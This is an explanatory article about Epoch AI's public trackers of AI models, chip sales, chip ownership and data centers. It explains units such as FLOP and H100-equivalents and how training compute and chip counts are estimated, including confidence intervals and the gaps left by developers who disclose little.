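# Epoch AI and other public trackers of AI models, GPU clusters and compute stocks

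## What the public trackers count, and in what units

Training and running modern AI systems takes very large amounts of computing power, or compute. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies seldom disclose how many of these chips they have or how much compute went into a given model. Trackers are public databases that record or estimate these figures from company accounts, analysts' reports, customs records, permits and satellite images. Researchers, journalists and officials use them to follow how fast AI is growing and which companies and countries control the chips it depends on.

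Most of the trackers in wide use come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Epoch AI opened its data hub with one collection of about 800 historically significant AI models and another of about 180 very large ones. By late 2026 the hub offered nine databases on compute, along with other databases on benchmark scores, company finances and opinion polls. Anyone may download and reuse the data with credit.

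### The nine databases

AI Models grew out of those two early collections. Epoch AI now puts it at more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950, but its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), still gives "over two thousand", so a row count from the download is the safer figure to cite. The main measure is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. A model is labelled "frontier" if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released, and it keeps the label even if its compute is small by current standards.

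Five databases cover the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and a year or two later for the others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns those chips to the companies that own them, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute five American AI developers have available, rented or owned. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts for Microsoft in *AI Chip Owners* and for OpenAI in *AI Chip Users*. *AI Chip Imports* combines customs records with estimates of domestic production to work out which countries the chips end up in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers the silicon wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory that go into the chips of the four large American designers.

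AI Data Centers tracks individual sites through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI estimates that, as of December 3, 2026, the database includes 46% of the world's working AI compute. Most of its sites are in the United States. GPU Clusters lists more than 500 groups of linked chips that can work on one job. Much of the other data relies on Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a table of the speed, memory and power draw of more than 180 chip types.

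These databases overlap heavily, so adding their totals together would count some chips more than once. For example, one TPU in a Google building in Nebraska can appear in the sales, owners, users and data center figures.

The databases also differ in how recently they were updated. Epoch AI's index pages, *AI chips* and *AI data centers*, show updates in November 2026 for four of the nine databases, but none since March for GPU Clusters. Epoch AI launched the owners database on April 6 (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), the components database on May 8 and the users database on September 9.

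| Question | Database | Unit | Latest update, or launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How big was this training run? | AI Models | Total operations (FLOP) | Download refreshed daily |
| How fast is one chip? | Machine Learning Hardware | Operations per second | November 19, 2026 |
| How many AI chips exist? | AI Chip Sales | Chips; H100-equivalents | November 24, 2026 |
| How much chipmaking capacity do they absorb? | AI Chip Components | Share of world supply; dollars | Launched May 8, 2026; data to end of 2025 |
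| Who owns them? | AI Chip Owners | Chips; H100-equivalents | Launched April 6, 2026 |
| Who uses them? | AI Chip Users | H100-equivalents | Launched September 9, 2026; data to end of 2025 |
| Which countries are they in? | AI Chip Imports | Share of world compute | November 12, 2026 |
| Which sites are they in? | AI Data Centers | H100-equivalents; megawatts | November 23, 2026 |
| Which large clusters exist? | GPU Clusters | Performance; power draw; cost | March 13, 2026 |

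### Operations and operations per second

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while a chip or data center performs them at a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The total is like the distance of a journey, and the rate is like the speed of a car. Press reports often use "FLOPs" for both, so readers have to tell from context which one the writer means.

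Epoch AI's entry for *Google Omaha*, a site in Nebraska, lists the chips there at 3.93 × 10^20 operations per second. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training took a total of at least 10^23 FLOP. At its rated speed, Omaha could do that much arithmetic in 254 seconds. Real training takes longer, because chips fall short of their rated peak and do part of the work in slower, more precise number formats.

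A chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits, and it works faster but less precisely on shorter numbers. Epoch AI lists the Nvidia A100, a widely used chip from 2020, at 9.7 × 10^12 operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 6.2 × 10^14 on 8-bit numbers, about 64 times as many. A speed figure is therefore close to meaningless without its format, and comparing two chips requires the same format for both.

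### The H100-equivalent

To put different chips on one scale, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, or H100e: the number of Nvidia H100 chips whose rated speed would match theirs. It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10^15)

The constant is the H100's rating. A "dense" rating counts work on every number, while the higher "sparse" speeds that chipmakers also advertise apply only when the chip can skip zeros. Epoch AI prefers 8-bit speeds because developers now widely use 8-bit formats to run models and, at the major labs, to train them. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit speed. The choice of format usually makes little difference to the ratio, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed on most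 chips.

Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) put the speed of Amazon's Trainium2 at about 66% of the H100's. They estimate that Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had a total of about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, which comes to roughly 860,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

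The H100e value of Huawei's Ascend 910B is uncertain because the quoted 8-bit speeds of its variants range from 560 to 800 trillion operations per second, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100e per chip. You et al. sample from the whole range and estimate that the roughly 400,000 chips of this type that Huawei produced in 2024 equal 140,000 H100e, or 0.35 each.

Readers can use the same conversion to check published entries. Dividing Omaha's 3.93 × 10^20 operations per second by 1.979 × 10^15 gives about 199,000 H100e, the figure Epoch AI publishes for the site.

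Counting chips and counting compute can give quite different results. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the compute in those shipments doubled because newer, faster chips made up more of the mix. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the compute, according to an article in the Taiwanese press by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so the 18% should be checked against Epoch AI's database before it is repeated. The 10% matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

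Ranking sites by power gives yet another order. Epoch AI sizes data centers partly by IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overheads. In July 2026 its *Data centers* listed Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e, and Oracle's site for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100e. Abilene had more compute despite drawing less power because its chips provide over 50% more compute per megawatt.

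The power figures in AI Chip Sales add up the rated maximum draw of the chips alone. A whole data center typically needs about twice that much power, so a gigawatt of chips is not directly comparable to a gigawatt of data center capacity.

All of these H100e figures rest on speed as printed in a datasheet, which leaves out memory and the links between chips.

### Stock and flow

"Global AI compute" can mean the stock, all the AI chips in existence at a date, or the flow, the chips sold in a given quarter. Epoch AI approximates the stock by adding up sales. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) when the sales database opened in early 2026.

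The two measures give different growth rates. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An Epoch AI analysis of October 29, 2026 reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Both can be right, because the longer period includes a surge in sales in 2023.

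If each year's sales were 2.5 times the previous year's, the stock of all compute ever sold would also grow 2.5-fold a year. Taking this year's sales as 1, last year's would be 0.4, the year before's 0.16, and so on, for a total of about 1.67. Sixty percent of the stock would then be less than a year old, and 84% less than two years old. So if sales keep growing at their recent pace, growth in the stock should fall gradually from 3.3-fold a year towards 2.5-fold.

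This also explains why Epoch AI can leave chips in its totals after they break or their owners switch them off. As long as growth stays this fast, old chips are a small part of the total. Leaving them in would matter more if sales leveled off.

### Chips sold, delivered and running

The databases count chips at different stages between manufacture and use. AI Chip Components counts materials as they are used in manufacturing. At the end of September 2025, for instance, production of some Nvidia Blackwell chips had used logic wafers but not yet any packaging or memory.

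In AI Chip Sales, Epoch AI aims to count chips that are ready to install. For most designers, it estimates the number from revenue, which a chip company records when it delivers to its immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers and passes them on later. Installing the chips and switching them on can then take further weeks or months. The count excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not sold.

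New Carlisle illustrates the gap between chips bought and chips installed. When You and colleagues wrote up their Trainium estimates in early January 2026, they had no confirmation that a million chips were running there. They counted the million anyway, reasoning that Amazon must buy chips some time before it can install them.

If the stock of chips grows between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year and chips take three months to go from sale to use, the working stock is a fifth to a quarter smaller than the stock sold. Sales therefore give an upper estimate of what a company could run today, and evidence that its sites are operating is a better guide.

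Nvidia's fiscal quarters end a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly to estimate sales by calendar quarter. This smooths out any sudden jump in sales when a new chip arrives.

### Medians and 90% confidence intervals

Epoch AI usually gives a middle value and a range. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s in the first quarter of 2022, based on sales of about $1.77 billion at $12,000 per chip. This record covers only February and March, because Nvidia's fiscal quarter began on January 31. Nobody outside Nvidia knows the average price, and You et al. consider anything from $10,000 to $15,000 plausible. The same sales would amount to 177,000 chips at the lower price and 118,000 at the higher one.

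Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the uncertainty in price with the uncertainty in the other inputs. A computer picks a value for each input at random from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The published median is 147,645 chips, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 113,423 to 191,482, with five percent of the results below it and five percent above. Epoch AI believes this range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

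This interval is fairly narrow, spanning a factor of about 1.3 on either side of the median, compared with about 1.5 for most intervals in the sales database. The median's six digits don't indicate extra precision. Epoch AI leaves its estimates unrounded so that they add up slightly more accurately.

An interval of this kind is only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it. A pollster can calculate a margin of error from the sample size, but here someone has to judge which prices were plausible, and Epoch AI acknowledges some guesswork in the ranges behind AI Chip Users. If the true average price in early 2022 was $9,000, the interval for A100s would be too low, and drawing more samples from the wrong range would not correct it. Figures without an interval, such as Epoch AI's totals for chip spending, have no probability model behind them, so the missing range is not a sign of confidence.

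## Estimating how much computing power trained a model

Epoch AI's AI Models database has a field for each model's training compute, but it is filled in for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models (38%), according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the fields. Some of the training compute figures come directly from the developers. Epoch AI worked out the rest from what the developers or the press revealed, using methods that range from simple arithmetic to educated guesses.

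### Which models the database includes

A model can enter the database if it learns from data, somebody actually trained it, and reliable documents show that it exists. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* cites the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines to learn with artificial neurons, as a model that qualifies. Purely theoretical work on similar systems doesn't qualify, because it includes no trained model.

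Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the models as notable. A model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations or over a million monthly users, achieved the best performance of its time on a recognized benchmark, is historically important, or had a high training cost. The cost counts as high if it exceeds $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can also add models that seem equally important. Epoch AI's landing page for the database gives the citation threshold as 1,000 instead.

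"Frontier" also has two definitions. The landing page and the documentation overview give the top-ten rule, while the field guide counts only the top five and labels 138 models as frontier. Epoch AI clarified the criterion in May 2025, but its *Changelog* doesn't give the number. Anyone who needs the top ten at a given date can rank the models in the download. Under either definition, Epoch AI needs a compute figure to rank a model, so a leading model whose developer discloses nothing tends to be left out of the frontier group.

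Epoch AI also flags models as "large-scale" if they may have passed a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and 521 models have that flag. This list is better than the list of notable models for counting models above a threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half of them (156) were notable.

Coverage is best for language and image models from 2018 onward. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models from that period, but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. Epoch AI runs an automated search each week and adds other models by hand. Major releases should appear within two weeks, while less prominent ones can take months.

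Other fields hold the inputs to an estimate. Epoch AI has the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for 64% of models, the type of training chip for 32%, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. It also provides free-text notes on how it arrived at each figure, which are the first thing to read when judging one.

### Reported figures and counted operations

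Ideally, the developer publishes the total computing power used in training, but this has become rare for the largest models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks". It found 33 and lists a directly reported total for only one, Inflection AI's Inflection-2.

Readers can misread even a reported total by a factor of two, because not all developers count operations the same way. Some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts them as two, as chipmakers do in their speed ratings.

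If there is no reported total, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a pass forward through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a pass backward, to work out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

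Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × number of passes over the data

Epoch AI prefers counting to estimates from hardware because counting requires no assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula must include only the active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for 22 billion parameters and about 36 trillion tokens. Using all 235 billion would give 5.1 × 10^25, more than ten times as much and well above the EU threshold.

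The factor of 6 is also approximate. Google's original Transformer of 2017 had about 210 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the short formula gives 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference is due to the 62 million parameters in the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because looking up an entry in a table takes no arithmetic. These tables are a much smaller share of a model with tens of billions of parameters, so the error is smaller.

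### Chips, hours and utilization

The other way to calculate training compute starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed of one chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips spend the rest of their time waiting for memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%, but it has a value for only 63 of the 3,731 models it tracks. In nearly every other hardware estimate, utilization is an assumption based on comparable models.

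Epoch AI uses Meta's Llama 2 70B as the example in its field guide because Meta documented it unusually well, and its notes include both calculations. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of about 312 × 10^12 operations per second in the 16-bit format used for training. Epoch AI assumes 40% utilization:

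1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (311.84 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The two results are 8% apart. At full speed the chips could have done 1.93 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the results would match exactly if utilization were 43.5%. That is well inside the usual range, which is good evidence that neither Meta's token count nor its chip-hours are badly wrong.

Epoch AI enters 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the model, between the two results, and gives its utilization as 41.9%. That percentage is 8.1 × 10^23 divided by the number of FLOP the chips could have performed at full speed, so it does not provide extra support for the estimate.

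If Meta had published only the chip-hours, assuming 30% utilization would have given an estimate of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and assuming 50% would have given 9.7 × 10^23. Those estimates differ by a factor of less than two, and misreading the sources can easily cause a larger error. Meta's announcement also includes a figure of 3.3 million chip-hours, but that covers the whole Llama 2 family, and using it for the 70B model would nearly double the estimate. Using the A100's 8-bit speed, which is used to calculate H100-equivalents, would double it again.

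*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of only 15–35%, rather than 30–50%, for Chinese developers using Nvidia's H800, which has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. Utilization is lower still in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, because much of the work is running the model rather than training it. The paper's main text gives 5–20% for this stage and its appendix gives 1–10%, so it isn't clear which range Denain and Wu used. The choice could change the estimate several-fold for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

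Epoch AI's guesses about number formats can matter as much as its guesses about utilization. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but they didn't say which number format they used or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits. That leaves a fourfold uncertainty about how much computing power the training used.

### Estimates from benchmark scores and company remarks

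If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training hardware, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score and takes the median over all the benchmarks. Developers get better performance from the same compute over time, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

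To test this method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against a true value of 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 × 10^24, more than four times the true 1.0 × 10^24. These tests could only use models whose developers disclose enough to calculate their compute. The method is meant for models whose developers don't, and it might do worse on those.

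Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which do long calculations before they answer. Their scores depend partly on compute spent while answering, so they are no longer a good guide to training compute. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore on the mid-2025 list without a numerical estimate. Epoch AI judged only that each had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, because its developer had the chips and its performance suggested a large underlying model. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical estimate. Three of the eight are video generators, which Epoch AI judged by users' preferences because there were no standard benchmarks.

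Users who want to test whether more compute leads to better benchmark scores have to exclude compute estimates that were derived from benchmark scores, because including them would make the test circular. They can identify these estimates using the database's column for estimation method.

Company remarks are another source. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic told the writer after publication that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From comments like this, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. The range is wide because converting dollars into operations requires both a price per chip-hour and a utilization rate. Denain and Wu, who convert operations into dollars, allow $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilization. Together these give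 a nearly fivefold range, even without the uncertainty about what "a few tens of millions" means.

Some remarks give a model's training compute as a ratio to another model's. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI judged this too low, because the older Inflection-2 had used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and performed worse, so it entered that figure instead.

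### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI labels each estimate "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". The true value should be within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and a factor of about 30 of a "Speculative" one. Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined these ranges as 90% confidence intervals.

Epoch AI labels a compute figure Confident when the total is reported, or when it is estimated from hardware and only the utilization is missing. MedBERT's estimate is Likely because it is ambiguous by a factor of four. Epoch AI's example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because the training time and the number of chips come from secondhand reports.

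A reader can also use the labels to work out how far apart two estimates must be to rank the models. If the errors in two estimates with the same label are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the margin of error on their ratio is √2 times as wide on that scale as the margin on either estimate. For two Likely models, the margin grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 10^1.41, or about 26, so one has to be listed at 26 times the other for 95% confidence that it used more compute.

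| Label of both models | 90% interval around a figure of 10^25 FLOP | Ratio needed to rank them with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | About 5 |
| Likely | 10^24 to 10^26 | About 26 |
| Speculative | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 | About 120 |

Many comparisons between estimates are inconclusive. In an August 2026 table, Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 5.8 × 10^24, and labels both estimates "Likely". Based on the labels alone, there is about a 60% chance that DeepSeek's model used more. Its estimate is also too uncertain to show whether it passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is 3% higher.

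The same table lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, both labelled Speculative. Although Grok 4's figure is 7.6 times as large, the chance that it used more compute is only about 75%. The chance may be higher in practice, because if both estimates share a wrong assumption, their errors go in the same direction and partly cancel in the ratio. Readers can check for shared assumptions in the notes for each entry.

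Epoch AI's confidence label applies to the least certain of three fields (training compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that are empty. The compute figure can therefore be more certain than its label. A model can also have a label that doesn't reflect compute, because the compute field is empty. Claude Fable 5, for example, is listed as Confident but has no compute figure. This is common, since 95% of Epoch AI's models have a confidence label and 38% have a compute figure.

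### A contradicted estimate: GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without saying how much compute it had used to train the model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores.

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, which came out that August. Yet Epoch AI's entry for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, slightly above the old figure for GPT-4.5. If the September argument is right, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

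The error is more likely to be in the figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's main training stage cost around $200 million and Grok 4's training around $500 million. Grok 4 is listed at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so at the same price per operation, $200 million would have bought about 2 × 10^26. That is three times the estimate from benchmark scores, which is a large error but within the range Epoch AI had found in its own tests.

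From about September 2024, developers had new ways to train finished models to reason. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these could replace about nine-tenths of the main training compute at equal performance. GPT-4.5 was a large model that did not use them, so a method based only on scores underestimates its training compute.

Epoch AI's articles sometimes give compute estimates for closed models that are missing from its downloadable database. In January 2025, it estimated the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores, but kept the results out of the database because they were too speculative. The August 2026 table had no figure for GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4, although the mid-2025 list gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4.

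### The current leading models

Of the 31 models from 2026 in the August table, 29 (94%) have no compute estimate. These include all 18 from American developers, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The two with estimates are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5.

The 94% needs some care, since the 31 include smaller versions such as GPT-5.4 Mini and several models that may share a single large training run. Nine were still marked "Unverified", so Epoch AI may yet fill some of the gaps. But missing figures were less common in 2023, when 44 of the 70 notable models that came from a new training run had a compute figure.

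There appears to be no public estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten publications up to December 3, 2026, and none is about the training compute of a current model.

The nearest thing to a disclosure concerns GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of OpenAI's current model. In September, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive wrote that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. (The article's text has "server racks" instead of chips. Each rack holds 72 of them, so that would be more than 7 million.)

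OpenAI hasn't said how long the training took, so the number of chips gives only a very rough estimate of the compute used. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format. With 100,000 chips at 30–50% utilization, one month of training would come to at least 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP and four months to as much as 1.3 × 10^27. The chips are twice as fast in 8-bit format, so if OpenAI used that, the upper figure would be 2.6 × 10^27. Grok 4's 5.0 × 10^26 is well inside this range, so OpenAI's disclosure isn't enough to tell whether GPT-6 Astra used more compute than Grok 4, a model from July 2025.

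There is only speculation about Anthropic's models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed from Anthropic's overall compute supply that it trained its Mythos model with around 10^27 FLOP. His guess roughly matches the long-run trend, but the article found no reliable estimates for recent models to compare it with.

Because developers now disclose less, Epoch AI leaves the compute cell empty when it can't support a number, flags clearly large models as "possibly over 10^23", and publishes its more speculative figures in separate analyses. It also tracks developers' total compute in AI Chip Users, and in November 2026 it published an analysis of Anthropic's total compute spending. Revenue reports and chip contracts give some evidence for such totals even when nothing is known about any individual model.

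The empty cells make Epoch AI's best-known trend harder to check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, still puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year. But in September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, 14 months after that model's release. At fivefold a year, the record should have grown about 6.5-fold in that time, to over 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or a company may have passed Grok 4 by a wide margin without disclosing it, and the database doesn't show which.

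### Compute outside the main training run

The formula with the factor of 6 covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the pretrained model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Until about September 2024, this omission made little difference because most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Post-training compute has grown far faster since then. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it grows tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months if pretraining compute stayed constant.

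A count of pretraining tokens can therefore be accurate and still miss much of a recent model's compute. The hardware method includes post-training if the reported chip-hours do, but utilization is then lower and less certain. The database's March 2026 files have separate columns for post-training compute and for compute used to make synthetic training data, according to the column list reproduced in DataHub's *API Access*.

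Developers can train a small model on synthetic data written by a larger one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the compute behind the larger model should count toward the small one, so two people who agree on the facts could give very different totals for the small model.

In the database, a fine-tuned model's training compute includes that of the base model it started from, and 709 entries have a base model listed. Adding up the compute column would therefore count some training runs many times. Epoch AI removes separately fine-tuned models before it calculates growth rates.

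Most of a company's research compute doesn't go into final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. For these two, they took the research spending from the documents for the companies' stock market listings in January 2026 and estimated the cost of the final runs largely from Epoch AI's database.

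MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2%. These figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher. The rest of the spending went into smaller-scale tests, basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

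Epoch AI's database includes only public models. It dates each entry by publication or announcement, so a model that a company uses internally for six months before announcing it appears six months late. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought that the largest models at any given time were likely to be publicly known. This can't be checked with public data, because a model that a company kept secret would not appear in the frontier group, even if it were the largest.

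### Hardware disclosure and models from China

Developers often don't disclose even the type of chip they used. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the descriptions, code and any linked papers of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models. They found evidence of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in their final count.

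The survey's software treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware. Some code mentions CUDA only because the finished model will run on Nvidia chips, so the survey may overstate both Nvidia's share and the amount of hardware disclosure.

Closed models are no better documented. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI has training hardware data for only 38% of the closed models on its notable list, including cases where someone other than the developer supplied the information. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reportedly used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither says which chips trained which model. When the chip is unknown, the hardware method lacks the chip's peak speed as well as the training hours.

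Chinese developers have often been more open about their models than American ones. They usually let anyone download the model, which reveals the number of parameters, and many have also published the number of training tokens. In Epoch AI's August 2026 table, seven Chinese models from 2025 have a compute figure, and six of those figures are rated Likely or better. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 are the only two of the table's 13 Chinese models from 2026 that have one. Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5 have none even though anyone can download them, because a downloaded model doesn't show how many tokens it was trained on.

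Training compute can't always be estimated from hardware. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was the only notable developer in the Hugging Face survey to disclose that it had trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to news reports, DeepSeek used both Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4, but DeepSeek's own documents for the model don't mention this. Some disclosures appear only in Chinese-language announcements. Even when the number of Ascend chips is known, their rated speed can be uncertain, as with the 910B.

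Epoch AI has made a special effort to find Chinese models, but says its coverage of them may still be worse because Chinese documents and websites are harder for it to search. It believes this matters little for the largest models. In a January 2025 snapshot, 485 of 2,233 models were Chinese, meaning that at least one of the organizations behind each had its headquarters in China.

From that snapshot, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the ten largest Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold for the ten largest elsewhere. At that pace, the largest Chinese models would need about two years to reach the level the others had at the start of 2025. Another reasonable way of fitting the trend line gives rates of 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold, and a catch-up time of a year and a half. Both estimates draw on 49 Chinese models. Two compute figures for 2026 are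 too few to show whether the gap has since grown or narrowed.

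## Counting AI chips from company revenue

A model developer can keep the size of a training run secret, but a chip company with public shareholders has to report its revenue every quarter. This makes the world's supply of AI chips easier to estimate than the training compute of most recent models. For Nvidia, Google and AMD, Epoch AI builds its AI Chip Sales database on one formula:

Chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price of the chip

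Companies rarely publish revenue or prices for a single type of chip. Epoch AI splits reported revenue among chip types using executives' remarks, and works out prices from press reports and analysts' estimates. Dividing revenue by price doesn't suit Amazon, which puts its chips in its own data centers instead of selling them, so Epoch AI uses other evidence there. Its Huawei figures come from analysts, and its figures for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, come mainly from the company's annual report.

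### Nvidia

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the compute in the database, so errors in its figures matter most. Nvidia splits its Data Center revenue into "Compute" (chips and the servers around them) and "Networking" (the cables and switches that connect them), and Epoch AI starts from Compute. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next one, and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. A little of it comes from software and cloud rental (about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024), so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of it as hardware.

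Epoch AI then splits the revenue by chip. Nvidia launched its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) in late 2022 and its Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) in late 2024. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this split, but its executives often comment on it when they present results. They said, for example, that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. Epoch AI groups chips it can't separate, such as the H100 and H200, and ignores minor products.

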